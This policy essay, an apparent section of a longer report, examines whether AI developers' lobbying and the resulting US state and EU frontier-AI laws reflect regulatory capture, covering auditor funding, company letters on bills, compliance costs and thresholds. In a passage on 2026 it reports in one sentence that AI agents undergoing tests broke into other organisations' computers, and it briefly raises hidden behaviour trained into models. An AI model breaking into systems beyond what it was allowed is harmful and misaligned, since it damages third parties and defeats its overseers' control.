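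One remedy is to make auditors' income independent of the developers they audit. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that governments fund evaluators or arrange a common pool, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A pool would help most if developers couldn't also choose their evaluators, because otherwise they could still reward a lenient one with more work.

### Agreements among the developers

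Frontier developers can bargain with each other much more easily than with eight billion people. There are only a few of them, they have lawyers, and they watch each other closely. They also have a reason to bargain, because a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but each might accept a slower pace if the others did too.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in frontier development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic also committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, and that Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators could make a broader bargain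 possible, because a developer won't slow down on a rival's word but might if independent experts confirmed that the rival had slowed down too.

Later that month, AI executives met President Trump and endorsed self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

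It is still unclear how far the companies have kept either promise. To judge this, outsiders would need to know who the evaluators are, what they can examine, and whether they can publish criticism without the company's permission. A company could appoint an evaluator, withhold its most worrying model from them, and still claim to have kept its promise.

Even if every company kept its promises, the agreement might be too weak. Suppose basic evaluations would cost the developers $50 million a year in total and save them $80 million in accidents and lost customers. They would agree to those, and the public would benefit too. Suppose stricter evaluations would cost another $200 million, save the developers another $40 million, and spare everyone else $500 million of expected harm. Society would gain $340 million, but the developers would lose $160 million. They would stop at the basic version,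 because the public isn't part of the negotiation and so can't offer to cover their loss.

Developers could also use an agreement to raise their profits. A pact to release models more slowly might prevent accidents, but it might also let the companies spend less on research and charge more for old products. Ball notes that even sharing safety information can risk breaking antitrust law, and he sees this as a reason for an independent body to act as a go-between.

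California may make some of these promises compulsory. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to study whether frontier developers should have to host a verification organisation on site. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that he also set a deadline of 1 May 2027 for the criteria that verifiers must meet. Two months later, his administration recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations would also let the state order a company to shut down a model in an emergency.

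Hadfield was one of the advisers, and the plan resembles her regulatory markets more than Ball's voluntary scheme. Private organisations would still do the testing, but developers couldn't opt out and the state would decide what counts as safe enough. These are only proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and legislature will decide what becomes of them.

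## What AI developers have asked lawmakers to do

Entry-barrier capture predicts that the leading developers will ask lawmakers for strict duties, while corrosive capture predicts requests for weak ones. Their letters on particular bills test these predictions better than their speeches do, because in a letter a company usually names the clauses it wants changed.

A company that says it supports regulation may be endorsing only the general idea, backing a mild rule to replace a stricter one, or accepting a duty that will cost it money. The last is the best evidence that the company wants more than a good reputation. A company can also ask legislators to weaken a bill and still want more regulation than existing law imposes.

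### Altman's licence and OpenAI's request to the EU

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw the licence from a developer that broke its safety standards. His proposal is among the strictest from the head of a leading developer, and it resembles the control over entry that Stigler thought every powerful industry would seek.

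A month later Time reported that OpenAI had asked the European Union for lighter duties. The EU was drafting its AI Act, which puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and some lawmakers wanted to treat general-purpose models as high-risk too. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model wasn't high-risk in itself, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. On that view, the heaviest duties would fall on those customers. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. Time found that this version included several changes OpenAI had proposed.

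The two requests can be partly reconciled. OpenAI wrote its paper eight months before Altman testified, and a company can want licences for very capable future models but light rules for GPT-3. Still, Altman described a licence in general terms at a hearing in Washington with no bill under consideration, so asking for strict rules carried little risk for OpenAI. The EU was writing binding law, and lighter rules there could save the company money.

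OpenAI's request would also have divided duties between developers and their customers in a way that can reduce safety, according to the model by Laufer and colleagues. In the model, the regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer of a base model, the companies that adapt it, or both. The developer then decides how much to invest in safety and performance, the adapting companies add their own investments, and they all share the revenue.

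Suppose that without a law, the developer brings a model to a safety level of 6 and a medical software company raises it to 10. If the developer stopped at 4, the software company would raise it only to 8, and the less safe product would bring in less revenue. But if a law requires the software company to reach 9, the developer can stop at 4 because the software company has to raise the model the rest of the way. Patients then get a product at 9 instead of 10.

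Laufer and colleagues prove that this can happen under a broad range of costs, but only if the legal minimum is no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway. It never happens when the rule applies to the base developer alone. They assume that the regulator can measure safety and punish violations strictly, and that customers build on the developer's safety work instead of undoing it. The last assumption is doubtful for models that anyone can download and retrain.

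The final AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models as well as for high-risk uses. An expert described to Wei and colleagues attempts to raise the Act's computing threshold. The final threshold for the most capable models is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's.

### SB 1047, from introduction to veto

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, gave OpenAI and its competitors a binding American bill to support or oppose. The June version, as described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, roughly ten times the computing power of any model then in existence. Developers would have to write a safety protocol before training such a model, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, pass outside audits. They could not release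 a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee them.

The committee called these requirements "not onerous" because developers claimed to be doing much of this already. The penalties were more serious. For a model that cost $100 million to develop, excluding labour, the attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million, regardless of the model's cost.

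Large and small companies opposed the bill together. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Google told lawmakers the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Y Combinator, which funds startups, and more than 130 startup founders signed a letter against it. Corrosive capture, unlike the entry-barrier theory, predicts such an alliance.

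Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, made the entry-barrier argument in a letter to Wiener (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). It claimed that the cost of certifying a model's risks would fall hardest on startups and benefit "big tech", which has plenty of lawyers. The firm also pointed out that nearly every major developer had concerns about the bill. Both claims could be true if compliance would have cost the large companies more than they gained from weaker competition, but then they had no reason to seek the law.

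The firm's evidence that the bill would soon cover many startups was weak. It counted three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations and expected the number of covered models to at least triple within the year. But that figure was the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, which is further training of a model the bill already covers, so exceeding it in original training did not by itself bring any of the three under the bill. The firm's point that AI startups often raise more than $100 million was stronger, since some might eventually train a large enough model.

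Meta told Wiener that the bill required companies to meet testing standards that didn't exist and put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta let anyone download its Llama models, so it couldn't control how people changed them. Under the bill, the original developer would stay responsible for a modified model unless somebody retrained it with almost a third of the computing power needed to reach the original threshold. OpenAI had reported that 50 to 100 examples could start to change a model's behaviour, and the committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety against retraining up to the bill's limit. Meta's objection had merit, although accepting it would also have saved the company money.

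OpenAI said little about what the bill required of developers. In its letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because risks such as biological weapons are a matter of national security and federal agencies have the expertise. Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised any of the bill's provisions, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His reply was slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to enforcement by state agencies.

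The federal measures that OpenAI said it supported were much milder. It named three bills, which would give Congress's backing to the US AI Safety Institute, widen access to AI research resources, and fund education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to test a model or report an accident. OpenAI also cited its voluntary commitments to the White House. It may well have been sincere in arguing for federal regulation, but in practice it was asking California to drop a binding rule in favour of measures that required little of OpenAI.

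### What Anthropic wanted changed

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature it would support SB 1047 if legislators made a long list of changes. Under its proposal, companies would still have to publish a safety protocol, but they would decide what was in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act mainly against companies that failed to publish or follow a protocol, or lied about it. Anthropic also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, give companies 15 days to report incidents and remove references to criminal penalties.

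In return, developers would face more liability after a catastrophe. If weaknesses in a company's protocol contributed to the disaster, the company would share responsibility even if a criminal misused its model. Anthropic compared this with a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. The laptop's maker can't prevent that, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help.

The proposal would have reduced supervision, but it could still have been expensive for developers. A court might order a developer to pay billions of dollars for a disaster, far more than the bill's penalties for a missing document. But as with Weil's plan for strict liability, a company can't pay more than it owns.

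Anthropic also asked legislators to delete a section that would have required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices and banned them from discriminating unlawfully between customers. Anthropic reasonably considered the section unrelated to catastrophes. But the section might have helped small AI companies buy computing power on fair terms, so deleting it could have favoured larger ones. Even here, Anthropic asked to remove a duty from large companies rather than impose one on small companies.

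In August legislators adopted many of the changes. Wiener said the amendments took account of Anthropic's concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and what it had asked for. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and reduced the state's power to act before any harm occurred. But the bill still required audits, incident reports on a short deadline and identity checks on cloud customers, all of which worried Anthropic.

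Anthropic nevertheless thought the bill's benefits would "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It was prepared to accept duties it had tried to remove, which is better evidence of support for regulation than a general statement in favour of safety. But Anthropic already had a safety protocol, and it expected the burden on a company of its size to be manageable.

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The companies had complained that the bill covered too much, but Newsom's best-known objection was that it didn't cover smaller models. Other parts of his message were closer to what the industry had told him. He objected that the bill didn't consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he began the message by praising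 the state's lead in AI, with 32 of the world's 50 leading companies (Office of the Governor of California, 2024).

### The bill that replaced it

After SB 1047 was vetoed, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, with lighter duties. His office said the bill turned the developers' voluntary commitments into law to create "a level playing field". Anthropic endorsed it and contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

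SB 53 resembles what Anthropic asked for in July 2024. It sets a 15-day reporting deadline, lets each company write its own safety framework, and does not create a Frontier Model Division. Anthropic may have helped persuade the legislature, or the working group that Newsom appointed may have reached similar conclusions on its own.

The largest difference is that SB 53 omits the liability that Anthropic had offered in return for less supervision. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval, and it listed stronger incentives among the essential parts of any law. SB 53 still lets a company promise very little, so Anthropic endorsed a milder substitute. That may still have been the best choice available, since Newsom had already vetoed the stricter bill and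 the alternative might have been no law.

In August 2025, OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law, SB 53, lets California accept equivalent federal rules for incident reporting, but signing the European code isn't enough. Meta called SB 53 a positive step, while Andreessen Horowitz warned that it could entrench the largest companies, even though small companies are exempt from its heavier duties.

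### The European code and the Digital Omnibus

The Code of Practice that OpenAI mentioned explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. The European Commission published it in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing was not a large concession, because the Act's duties apply to every developer of a general-purpose model and the code gives signatories a simpler way to show that they comply. A company that planned to obey the law anyway had good reason to sign. Meta's refusal is more informative, since Meta gave up that advantage to avoid the code's commitments.

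Companies also took part in drafting the code. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that drafters diluted it at each stage until the protections for human rights became optional. The Commission says that independent experts wrote the code, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants, including academics, campaigners and companies. These accounts can both be accurate, since independent experts can still give way to the best-prepared participants.

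The complaint about human rights is serious, but it has little to do with catastrophes. The final code still requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. A critic would need to compare successive drafts with each company's requests to find out whether companies weakened those parts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, counts how often officials meet industry, but such counts can't replace that comparison.

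The Digital Omnibus is a clearer case of industry getting what it wanted. In June 2025, CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act. That November, the Commission proposed the Omnibus, which would simplify the Act and delay its requirements for high-risk uses. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission adopted the industry's demand uncritically. The Commission said companies could not reasonably comply before the technical standards were ready. According to The National Law Review, the resulting law took effect in July 2026 and delays the high-risk requirements until December 2027 or August 2028.

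Late standards are a real problem for companies that have to meet them, but delay also saves those companies money, so the result fits both explanations. The postponed duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not the training of frontier models. The Omnibus shows that companies welcomed weaker AI regulation in general, but it is therefore less useful for judging what they wanted from catastrophic-risk rules.

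### What changed in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were supporting stricter duties than they had accepted before. Both backed Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual audits and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Two years earlier, Anthropic had told California that a 72-hour deadline would distract people responding to an incident, and had worried that badly run audits might miss the main dangers. OpenAI had opposed a California bill with both requirements. Long-held policy preferences therefore can't fully explain either company's support for the Illinois law.

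The companies may have changed their minds because models had become more dangerous. They also knew more about compliance after months under California's law, and supporting a state law with a $3 million maximum penalty may have seemed better than waiting for a harsher one. New York had already passed a revised version of its RAISE Act, so the same reporting deadline in Illinois added little burden. The companies' position on audits is a better test of whether they would accept new obligations, because New York doesn't require audits.

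Over the summer, developers disclosed that AI agents undergoing tests had broken into other organisations' computers. In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, going further than its 2024 letter, which had praised voluntary commitments. But later that month it signed the voluntary White House accord. Its call for national rules shows support only in principle until OpenAI backs a particular bill with tests, deadlines and penalties, and keeps backing it when Congress considers a weaker one.

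Anthropic's call for a slowdown and its promise to host outside evaluators weren't about a particular bill, so they don't show what the company would accept in a law.

### Why a careful company might want a rule

A company can profit from a safety rule without seeking a rent. Suppose two developers are each considering an extra month of tests before release. The tests would cost each developer $20 million and save it $30 million in accidents. But a developer that waits alone also loses $50 million because customers move to its competitor, which leaves it $40 million worse off. If a law makes both wait, neither loses customers, each gains $10 million, and the public is safer.

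Laufer and colleagues find that the same logic applies to a base developer and a company that adapts its model. Each may spend too little on safety because the other shares the benefit and might leave the work to them. A strict enough standard for both prevents this and can raise both companies' profits. The analysis doesn't cover competing developers, but it supports the general idea that a company may want the government to bind it along with others.

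Anthropic's letters fit this explanation. It told California that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and that some of its competitors still had no safety protocol. But a law that makes competitors do what Anthropic already does raises their costs more than Anthropic's, so the theory of raising rivals' costs also predicts this support. The first explanation is more plausible if the required work protects outsiders and the company also accepts duties it doesn't yet meet. Anthropic accepted mandatory audits in California and Illinois, which counts in its favour.

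### Which prediction the requests support

The table lists the companies' positions on the measures discussed here.

| Measure | Company | Position | Change requested | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | OpenAI | Opposed | Federal policy instead | Vetoed |
| SB 1047 | Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Companies design their own protocols; liability after a catastrophe; no new agency; 15 days to report | Many changes adopted, but audits and the short deadline stayed; vetoed |
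| SB 1047 | Google | Opposed | Rejection of the bill | Vetoed |
| SB 1047 | Meta | Opposed | No duties based on unwritten standards; lighter obligations for open models | Vetoed |
| SB 1047 | Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | No criminal liability, new duties or shutdown requirement that could burden startups | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | Endorsed | Disclosure instead of technical mandates | Adopted, without liability for catastrophes |
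| SB 53 | OpenAI | Asked for an alternative route | Accept the EU code or a federal agreement as compliance | Federal equivalents possible for incident reports |
| SB 53 | Meta | Called it a positive step | None in its public statement | Signed |
| SB 53 | Andreessen Horowitz | Critical | Avoid regulating how companies develop models | Signed, with small developers exempt from heavier duties |
| EU AI Act | OpenAI | Supported its aims | Don't treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves | Separate duties for general-purpose models |
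| EU Code of Practice | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Varied during drafting | In use since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Meta | Refused to sign | Commitments no wider than the Act | Published without Meta's agreement |
| Digital Omnibus | Google and Meta, through CCIA Europe | Supported a delay | Pause parts of the AI Act | High-risk duties delayed to 2027 and 2028 |

Most of these requests would have weakened the rules, delayed them or made them easier to satisfy. That favours the corrosive-capture prediction for Google and Meta, and for OpenAI until 2025. Andreessen Horowitz also opposed stricter rules. Both theories predict this for an investor in startups, but only corrosive capture predicts that the leading developers would be on the same side. A trade association's request is weaker evidence about its members than a letter they signed themselves, so the case against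 Google rests mainly on SB 1047.

Anthropic doesn't fit either prediction well. It wanted weaker duties than SB 1047 first contained but stronger ones than existing law, and it was willing to bear some of the cost. OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits suggests that it has moved in the same direction. Altman's proposal for a licence remains the best evidence for the entry-barrier theory, but OpenAI didn't ask for a licence in its letter on SB 1047 or its request on SB 53.

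## Whether the rules keep competitors out

A safety law could shut out competitors even if the leading developers never asked for that, so the enacted laws need to be examined separately from the lobbying. The theory of entry-barrier capture predicts that these laws will cover new and growing companies. The three American state laws mostly leave such companies out, including some that could one day compete at the frontier.

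### Who the laws cover

| Law | Computing threshold | Revenue test for the heavier duties | Open-weight models | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year | Same duties as closed models | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year | Same duties as closed models | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
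| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year | Same duties as closed models | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations for the strictest duties | None | Lighter documentation below the threshold, no exemption above it | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company that exceeds the states' computing threshold but not their revenue threshold has few obligations. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a short report giving details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But under AGORA's text of SB 53, the state can collect its civil penalty only from large developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and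 the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limit their main penalties in the same way.

The companies above both thresholds probably include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the five that Mondaq's *Illinois SB 315* names as potentially covered. The laws also apply to foreign developers if people in those states can use their models, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. They don't cover models trained with too little computation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published figures for its V3 model of December 2024 that imply about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold. Its later models may be larger.

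The revenue test also counts the revenue of a developer's parent and sister companies. Meta's advertising revenue alone puts it over the threshold, and any other conglomerate that entered the market would face the heavier duties with its first frontier model. An independent startup would not face them at that point, however much it had raised from investors. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $2 billion in 2025 without a product to sell. If it trained a model as large as OpenAI's, it would owe only the lighter duties until its annual revenue passed $500 million.

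New York's original test could have covered such a company. The RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the spending test with the revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The new test helps well-funded startups, and the lower penalties help the developers that remain covered. Peltzman's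 theory would predict a bargain that benefits both groups, but lawmakers who wanted to protect the leading developers from startups would have had good reason to keep the spending test.

None of the three state laws puts extra duties on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models, so it doesn't stop them from releasing weights. A startup that adapts someone else's frontier model doesn't appear to count as a frontier developer in California or New York, because both states define the term by the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use. SB 1047 would have treated open models much more harshly, which was one of Meta's main complaints.

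New York and Illinois require large developers to register, which looks a little like the licence Altman proposed in 2023. New York forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But developers have to give ownership details and contact names in the statement, and neither state's act lists safety grounds for rejecting one. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A new AI developer can register by filling in a form and paying its share of the agency's costs, which is a much lower barrier than the one Stigler described in the airline industry, where the regulator could keep a new carrier out for decades.

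The EU AI Act fits the entry-barrier theory better. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, had identified 12 developers with models above 10^25 operations, including Mistral, a French company much smaller than its American rivals. The maximum fine can also be a larger share of a small company's revenue. It is €15 million, or 30 percent of annual revenue, for a company with €50 million in revenue, but 3 percent for one with €40 billion. Regulators can impose smaller fines, and the Code of Practice gives smaller companies simpler ways to comply. Even so, a lawmaker who wanted to spare new competitors would have written something closer to the American exemption.

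### What compliance costs

No government appears to have published an estimate of what the three state laws cost a developer. Most of the figures in the public debate come from other laws.

Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) reports that PerceptIn, an autonomous-vehicle startup, spent more than $344,000 on compliance per deployment project, more than twice what it spent on research and development, and later closed. SB 53 would have required nothing of PerceptIn, because it wasn't a frontier developer. The article also cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. A 2021 study for the European Commission gives that figure only as an upper estimate for high-risk uses by companies that do none of the required work already.

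Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that the costs many state AI laws impose far beyond the state's borders outweigh their local benefits. The essay was published by Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in companies that would bear some of those costs. The argument may be right about a state that writes its own rules for hiring software, but it is weaker for the three frontier laws, which share most of their definitions. Mondaq reports that OpenAI released a single governance framework designed to align with all three.

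An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers used in 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $140 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. In a 2024 study, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

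PerceptIn's $344,000 would add about a quarter of one percent to the cost of a $140 million training run. Even the hypothetical $20 million annual compliance bill from the earlier examples would add only 14 percent in the first year, or 2 percent for a $1 billion run. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to write a safety framework; chips are a much larger obstacle. But at the EU's lower threshold, training would cost about $14 million by the same arithmetic, so a $20 million compliance bill would more than double the cost of entering the market.

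The annual audit in Illinois is the hardest cost to predict. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and can't have a financial interest in the developer. In *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Schweikert (2026) reports that Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. If only a few auditors qualify, they could charge high prices, which would be hardest on companies just above the revenue threshold. But the state could fine a company that refused to hire an auditor at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, unless a court counted several violations. Fines that low can't do much to keep competitors out, and they may not do much to make a rich developer comply.

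New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running the programme. If it cost $5 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would pay $1 million. A sixth developer would lower each share to about $833,000. The developers already paying would therefore save money whenever another company grew large enough to be charged, but the saving would be trivial next to the business they might lose to that company.

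### Companies that grow past the threshold

Fortune (2024) reports that outgrowing an exemption is costly for companies and that some deliberately stay just below the threshold.

Trebbi and Zhang estimated how much of their wage bills American employers spent on work that regulation requires, using data on the tasks in different occupations from 2002 to 2014. The average was between 1.34 and 3.33 percent. The share was highest at firms with about 500 employees, where it was around 40 percent higher than at small or large firms. The study covers all kinds of regulation, so it is little help in estimating the size of the effect in AI. But it suggests that SB 53 is hardest on a company with perhaps $600 million in revenue, which has lost its exemption and doesn't yet have a large compliance department.

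Such a company might not have long to prepare. In Illinois, a developer must arrange annual audits starting 90 days after it first qualifies as large, although no developer has to start before 2028. Revenue can also grow quickly. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, passed $500 million in annualised revenue in 2025, about three years after its founding. The state laws would have applied to it only if it had also trained a frontier model, which most companies that sell AI products never do.

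The computing threshold will also become easier to cross. Only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in mid-2026, but Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. One developer may train ten of those, so the number of companies will grow more slowly. If the price of computing power halved every two and a half years, the $140 million training run would cost $35 million after five years. None of the three laws adjusts the $500 million revenue test for inflation, so its real value would also fall over time.

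Lawmakers can move the thresholds. California's Department of Technology must review them every year from 2027 and recommend changes so that the heavier duties apply only to "well-resourced" developers at the frontier. The legislature doesn't have to follow its advice. In the law's findings, the legislature says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier but warns that they may one day build dangerous models. If the thresholds stay where they are while dozens of smaller companies pass them, and the leading developers lobby to keep them there, the entry-barrier account will become much more convincing.

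### Requests that would burden rivals alone

The clearest requests for protection from competitors concern China, and they fall outside the safety laws.

In its March 2025 proposals to the White House for a national AI plan, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and suggested that the United States and its allies ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy and create security risks. Two months earlier, DeepSeek had released a cheap open-weight model that rivalled some of OpenAI's best. A ban would have cost OpenAI nothing and removed a competitor that was pushing prices down.

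OpenAI's proposed ban on Chinese models also has a security rationale. Chinese authorities can require a company to hand over data, and DeepSeek's app sends users' conversations to servers in China. The authorities might also press a developer to train hidden behaviour into a model. An American company can keep its data out of China by downloading DeepSeek's model and running it on its own computers. Hidden behaviour would still be possible, though testing the models would be a more limited response than banning them. Because OpenAI's wording tied the ban to privacy and security risks, officials could have applied it narrowly or to nearly everything China produces. The plan the White House published in July 2025 told officials to evaluate Chinese models and didn't ban them.

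In its own submission that month, Anthropic instead asked for stricter controls on exports of advanced chips. Its security argument is that computing power largely determines who can build the most capable models, so limiting China's supply of chips would slow the Chinese military's progress in AI. The commercial benefit to Anthropic is also obvious. DeepSeek and Alibaba would have fewer chips for training, while Anthropic could keep buying them, possibly at lower prices. Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposed the controls and had an equally obvious interest in doing so.

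Two facts make a purely commercial explanation of Anthropic's support for chip export controls less likely. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before Anthropic had released a product, so Anthropic was supporting a policy that others had created for security reasons. In September 2025, Anthropic also stopped selling its services to majority Chinese-owned companies, which an executive told the Financial Times would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is a large sum to give up for appearances, though the decision may also have protected Anthropic's business by making it harder for Chinese developers to train their models on Claude's answers.

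Neither request would create compliance costs that keep American startups out, although a ban on Chinese models would hurt startups that build on them. Both requests fit Stigler's theory better than anything the leading developers have won in the state safety laws, because they target foreign competitors, which have no votes and few allies in Congress. Trade and security policy is probably a better place to look for protectionism than SB 53.

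### The market in 2026

New companies continued to raise money after California passed its law. Reflection AI, an American startup that plans to build open frontier models, announced $2 billion in funding in October 2025, ten days after Newsom signed SB 53. Humans&, a laboratory founded by former employees of Anthropic, xAI and Google, announced $480 million in January 2026, the month the law took effect. These investors evidently didn't think the law had closed the market to newcomers. They may have expected the exemption to protect their companies, or thought the law too weak to matter.

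Developers of open-weight models have also stayed close to the leaders. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The practical gap may be wider, because training specifically for benchmarks can raise a model's scores more than its general ability. But the market doesn't look closed to competitors when free models arrive within a few months of the leaders' products.

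None of this shows what effect the laws have had. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the other two state laws haven't taken effect. There is no good comparison group either, because nearly every important developer has customers in California. Investment and chip supplies also changed greatly over the same months, and either change could hide a modest effect.

In a few years, a better test would be to look at companies close to the thresholds. If many of them trained models with 9 × 10^25 operations and hardly any used slightly more than 10^26, they would probably be avoiding the law. Their reason might be the high cost of compliance or a dislike of disclosure, but chip prices would be unlikely to explain the pattern.

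### What happened after the EU's data-protection law

Critics of AI regulation often point to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce in May 2018. It limits how organisations use personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* notes that several studies associate the GDPR with fewer new apps and more market concentration, and argues that the AI Act repeats the GDPR's mistakes.

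Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and concentration rose by 17 percent, measured by the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares. In a market split equally among four vendors, a similar rise would require one to grow to about 43 percent and the others to shrink to 19 percent each. The increase came mainly from vendors that handle personal data, especially Google and Facebook.

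By the end of 2018 the overall changes had disappeared, although the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators had watched most closely. A researcher who stopped collecting data that summer would have concluded that the large vendors had made a lasting gain. A study of SB 53 that relied on the law's first few months could likewise mistake a temporary effect for a lasting one, and it could miss a burden that builds up slowly.

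Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found larger effects on entry. They examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. This is strong evidence that a well-meant rule can discourage small producers, including some whose products people would have liked.

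Frontier AI differs from both markets in ways that should make the effect smaller. The GDPR applies to almost everyone who handles Europeans' personal data in an organised way, including a student who builds an app alone. The state AI laws don't apply to that student, and their main costs fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU's AI Act is closer to the GDPR because it has no such revenue threshold, although a student couldn't afford to train a model large enough to fall under its strictest duties.

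Exempt companies could still lose sales, as the precedent suggests. Websites chose which vendors to drop, and many kept the familiar ones. A hospital choosing an AI system might likewise prefer a developer that has passed the Illinois audit, even though the law doesn't require its smaller competitors to have one. Mondaq expects the large developers' standards to become benchmarks for the rest of the industry. A smaller company would then have to pay for a voluntary audit or risk losing the sale. That would put it at a disadvantage, but if the audits are good, they would also give the hospital useful information about its suppliers.

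## Who controls which rules come to a vote

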